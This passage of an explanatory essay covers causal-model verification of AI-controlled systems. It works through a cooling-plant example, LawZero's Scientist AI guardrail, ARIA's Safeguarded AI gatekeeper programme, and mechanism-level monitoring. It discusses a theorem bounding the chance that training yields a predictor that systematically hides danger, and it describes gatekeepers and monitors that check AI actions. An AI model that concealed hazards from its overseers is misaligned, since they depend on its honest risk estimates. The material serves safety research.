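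Bengio and colleagues also derive bounds for observations that are not independent, which hold with a chosen probability. With probability at least 95%, Bayesian updating never lowers the weight of the true theory below 5% of its starting value. A verifier can therefore keep every theory whose weight has not fallen that far and use the highest risk that any of them predicts. In the plant, neither theory's weight ever changes, so the verifier keeps both and correctly reports 9.0%.

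This rule no longer depends on guessing the right starting weights, but it makes the verifier reject often. The logs are also compatible with theories in which the risk at V = 0 is as high as 73.5%, the upper end of the bounds from the section on certification. If any of these theories is a candidate, the verifier has to keep it. The only ways to lower the bound are to exclude such theories on other grounds or to run an experiment.

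### LawZero's predictor

LawZero, a non-profit whose scientific director is the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, wants to build an AI system that estimates such probabilities for questions in ordinary language. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) presents the system, called Scientist AI, as a possible guardrail that would block other AI systems' actions when it predicted harm.

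*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) sets out the theory. The training data would separate facts, such as measurements, from records of what somebody said. Training would push the predictor towards the average prediction of all causal models, weighted by how plausible each one is given the data. The predictor would treat its own published answers as interventions, so that it could forecast the effects of giving a certain answer.

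Under the guardrail, the system withholds an answer if giving it would raise the log-odds of harm by at least a set threshold, compared with withholding it. (The log-odds of a probability p are the logarithm of p/(1 − p).) With a threshold of 0.5, the system would withhold an answer that raised the risk from 1% to 2%, which adds 0.70 to the log-odds, but give one that raised it from 40% to 50%, which adds only 0.41. Because the rule can block a small increase in a low risk yet allow a larger increase in a high one, a plant with a fixed 5% limit would need a separate check on the total risk.

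The main theorem addresses a different worry, that training might produce a predictor that systematically hides danger. It states that

chance of a dangerous predictor ≤ C × R.

R is the largest share of dangerous predictors among randomly initialised ones with similar training loss. C is the largest factor by which training could increase that share. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the chance of training a dangerous predictor would be at most one in a million. Bengio and colleagues argue that R is tiny because serious harm would take many coordinated errors. They expect C to be small because training never rewards a predictor for the consequences of its answers. They cannot calculate either number directly, and they note that experiments could refute the claim that R is small but could not by themselves confirm it.

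In this theorem, "dangerous" means dangerous according to the weighted average of causal models, rather than in the real world. If that average underestimates a hazard, a perfectly trained predictor will underestimate it too. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge this, and their argument does not cover mistakes caused by a lack of data.

A predictor that only observes can't always determine causal structure. Bengio and colleagues require the data to reveal, in the long run, as much about the true causal model as all observable facts would. But if the observable facts don't distinguish two models, the data can meet this requirement without ruling out either. They give a harmless example, in which no data can show whether an object's mass in kilograms determines its mass in pounds or the reverse.

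The plant example is less harmless. Bengio and colleagues suggest initially favoring causal models with short descriptions. The theory that the valve does nothing is shorter than the true one, because it needs neither a hidden load nor a rule for how operators respond to it. If each extra bit of description halves a theory's starting weight, three extra bits would leave the true theory with a weight of about 11%. The average risk at V = 0 would then be 4.7%, and the controller would again meet the 5% limit.

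However, a predictor that never acts can still learn from other people's experiments. If its data included the plant's randomised valve trials, the theory that the valve does nothing would soon lose almost all its weight. Scientists could also run experiments to test the predictor's hypotheses and add the results to the data for a later training run. So the objection mostly applies to actions that nobody has tried.

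Bengio and colleagues assume that each future event follows the same mechanism as some past event. This is reasonable for coolant and heat, but for staff who start to trust an automatic controller, it holds only if the data already contain a similar case, perhaps from another plant.

### Finding which mechanism has changed

Because mechanisms may change after a system is certified, some researchers want the world model to track the conditions under which the certificate holds. *Structural Causal World Models for Safety Assurance of AI-based Autonomy* (Zou, Stefanakos and Shahbeigi Roudposhti, 2026) proposes a structural causal model that combines the system's surroundings, its internal condition, the uncertainty about both, and explicit safety constraints, and illustrates it with self-driving cars. The model is meant to help engineers trace how hazards arise, derive safety requirements from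 them, and monitor the car while it drives.

Zou (2026) points out in *What Today's "World Models" Can and Cannot Tell Us About Safety* that a model may learn that collisions are more common in poor visibility without showing how the risk changes when visibility gets worse. For instance, human drivers slow down in fog, so their accident records understate the danger to a car that keeps its speed.

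A causal model also makes it possible to monitor each mechanism separately. In the plant, if sensors record the load, the valve opening, the temperature and the alarm, a monitor can calculate the leftover part of each equation every hour:

- for the load, L;
- for the temperature, T − 2L + V;
- for the alarm, A − T.

As long as nothing has changed, each of these averages 0. The table shows what happens after three different changes if the controller holds the valve at 1.

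| What changed | Load | Temperature | Alarm | Risk of overheating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3.7% |
| Staff raise the mean load by 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 5.9% |
| Dirt halves the effect of the coolant | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 5.9% |
| The alarm reads two units too low | 0 | 0 | −2 | 3.7% |

The heavier load and the dirt raise the average temperature by the same amount and lead to the same risk, so a monitor that measured only temperature could not distinguish them. But they need different responses. With the heavier load, opening the valve to 1.18 is enough to meet the 5% limit. With the dirt, the valve has to be opened to 1.36, and cleaning the heat exchanger would be better still. If the coolant had stopped working altogether, opening the valve would be useless, and the plant would have to reduce its load.

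Separate checks are also faster. Suppose engineers accept a 1% chance of a false alarm and want a 90% chance of detecting a real change. With independent hourly readings, checking the temperature equation detects the dirt after about 52 hours, while checking the temperature alone takes about 260. The first check is faster because the equation already accounts for changes in load.

Even so, the heavier load would take about 208 hours to detect. The plant would overheat in about 12 of those hours, compared with 8 if the load hadn't changed. Monitoring suits slow changes whose early effects are tolerable, but it can't help if the specification was meant to prevent even the first failure.

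Some changes also can't be detected until the policy acts differently. If the controller holds the valve at 0, the coefficient on the valve opening is multiplied by zero, so the dirt affects none of the three averages. The problem would appear only when the controller opened the valve to deal with extra heat. The controller could find it earlier by regularly moving the valve by small random amounts within the certified range. This uses a little coolant, but it tests the mechanism that the controller will rely on in an emergency.

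### The Safeguarded AI programme after May 2026

ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme is the largest public effort to build tools for this kind of verification. Its original plan was to show that advanced AI could work in safety-critical settings under mathematical guarantees. Its organisers hoped this would build agreement to deploy powerful AI only behind a "gatekeeper", a system that checks the AI's actions against a formal model.

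Ammann's revised thesis of May 2026 changes the plan in two ways. AI had progressed faster than expected, so ARIA moved £18 million from training specialised AI models to building open-source tools for formal modelling and proof. Ammann also judges that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely, so the programme now focuses on making society more resilient. By then ARIA had committed all the money for tools but still had some to allocate for applications.

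The tools are meant to let many AI agents write models, specifications and proofs in parallel. Finding a proof for a neural network that controls a power grid may be extremely hard, but checking a finished certificate can take little computation, so AI agents would do the searching and a small trusted program would do the checking. People then have to examine the model and the specification most carefully, and Ammann wants tools that draw attention to hidden assumptions and counterexamples. For machinery, the thesis describes a main controller, a run-time monitor and a backup controller that engineers certify together.

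Cybersecurity comes first among the applications. This is sensible because a program's text largely determines what the program does, so a verifier doesn't have to learn most of the mechanisms from logs. Energy grids, supply chains and medical devices come later, and they bring back the problems of confounding and changing mechanisms. For scientific models with uncertain causal structure, such as those of epidemics or the economy, Ammann suggests that verification may have to aim for consistency instead of correctness. But a consistent model can still be wrong about what an intervention does. For example, a consistent model of the cooling plant could wrongly treat the valve as having no effect.
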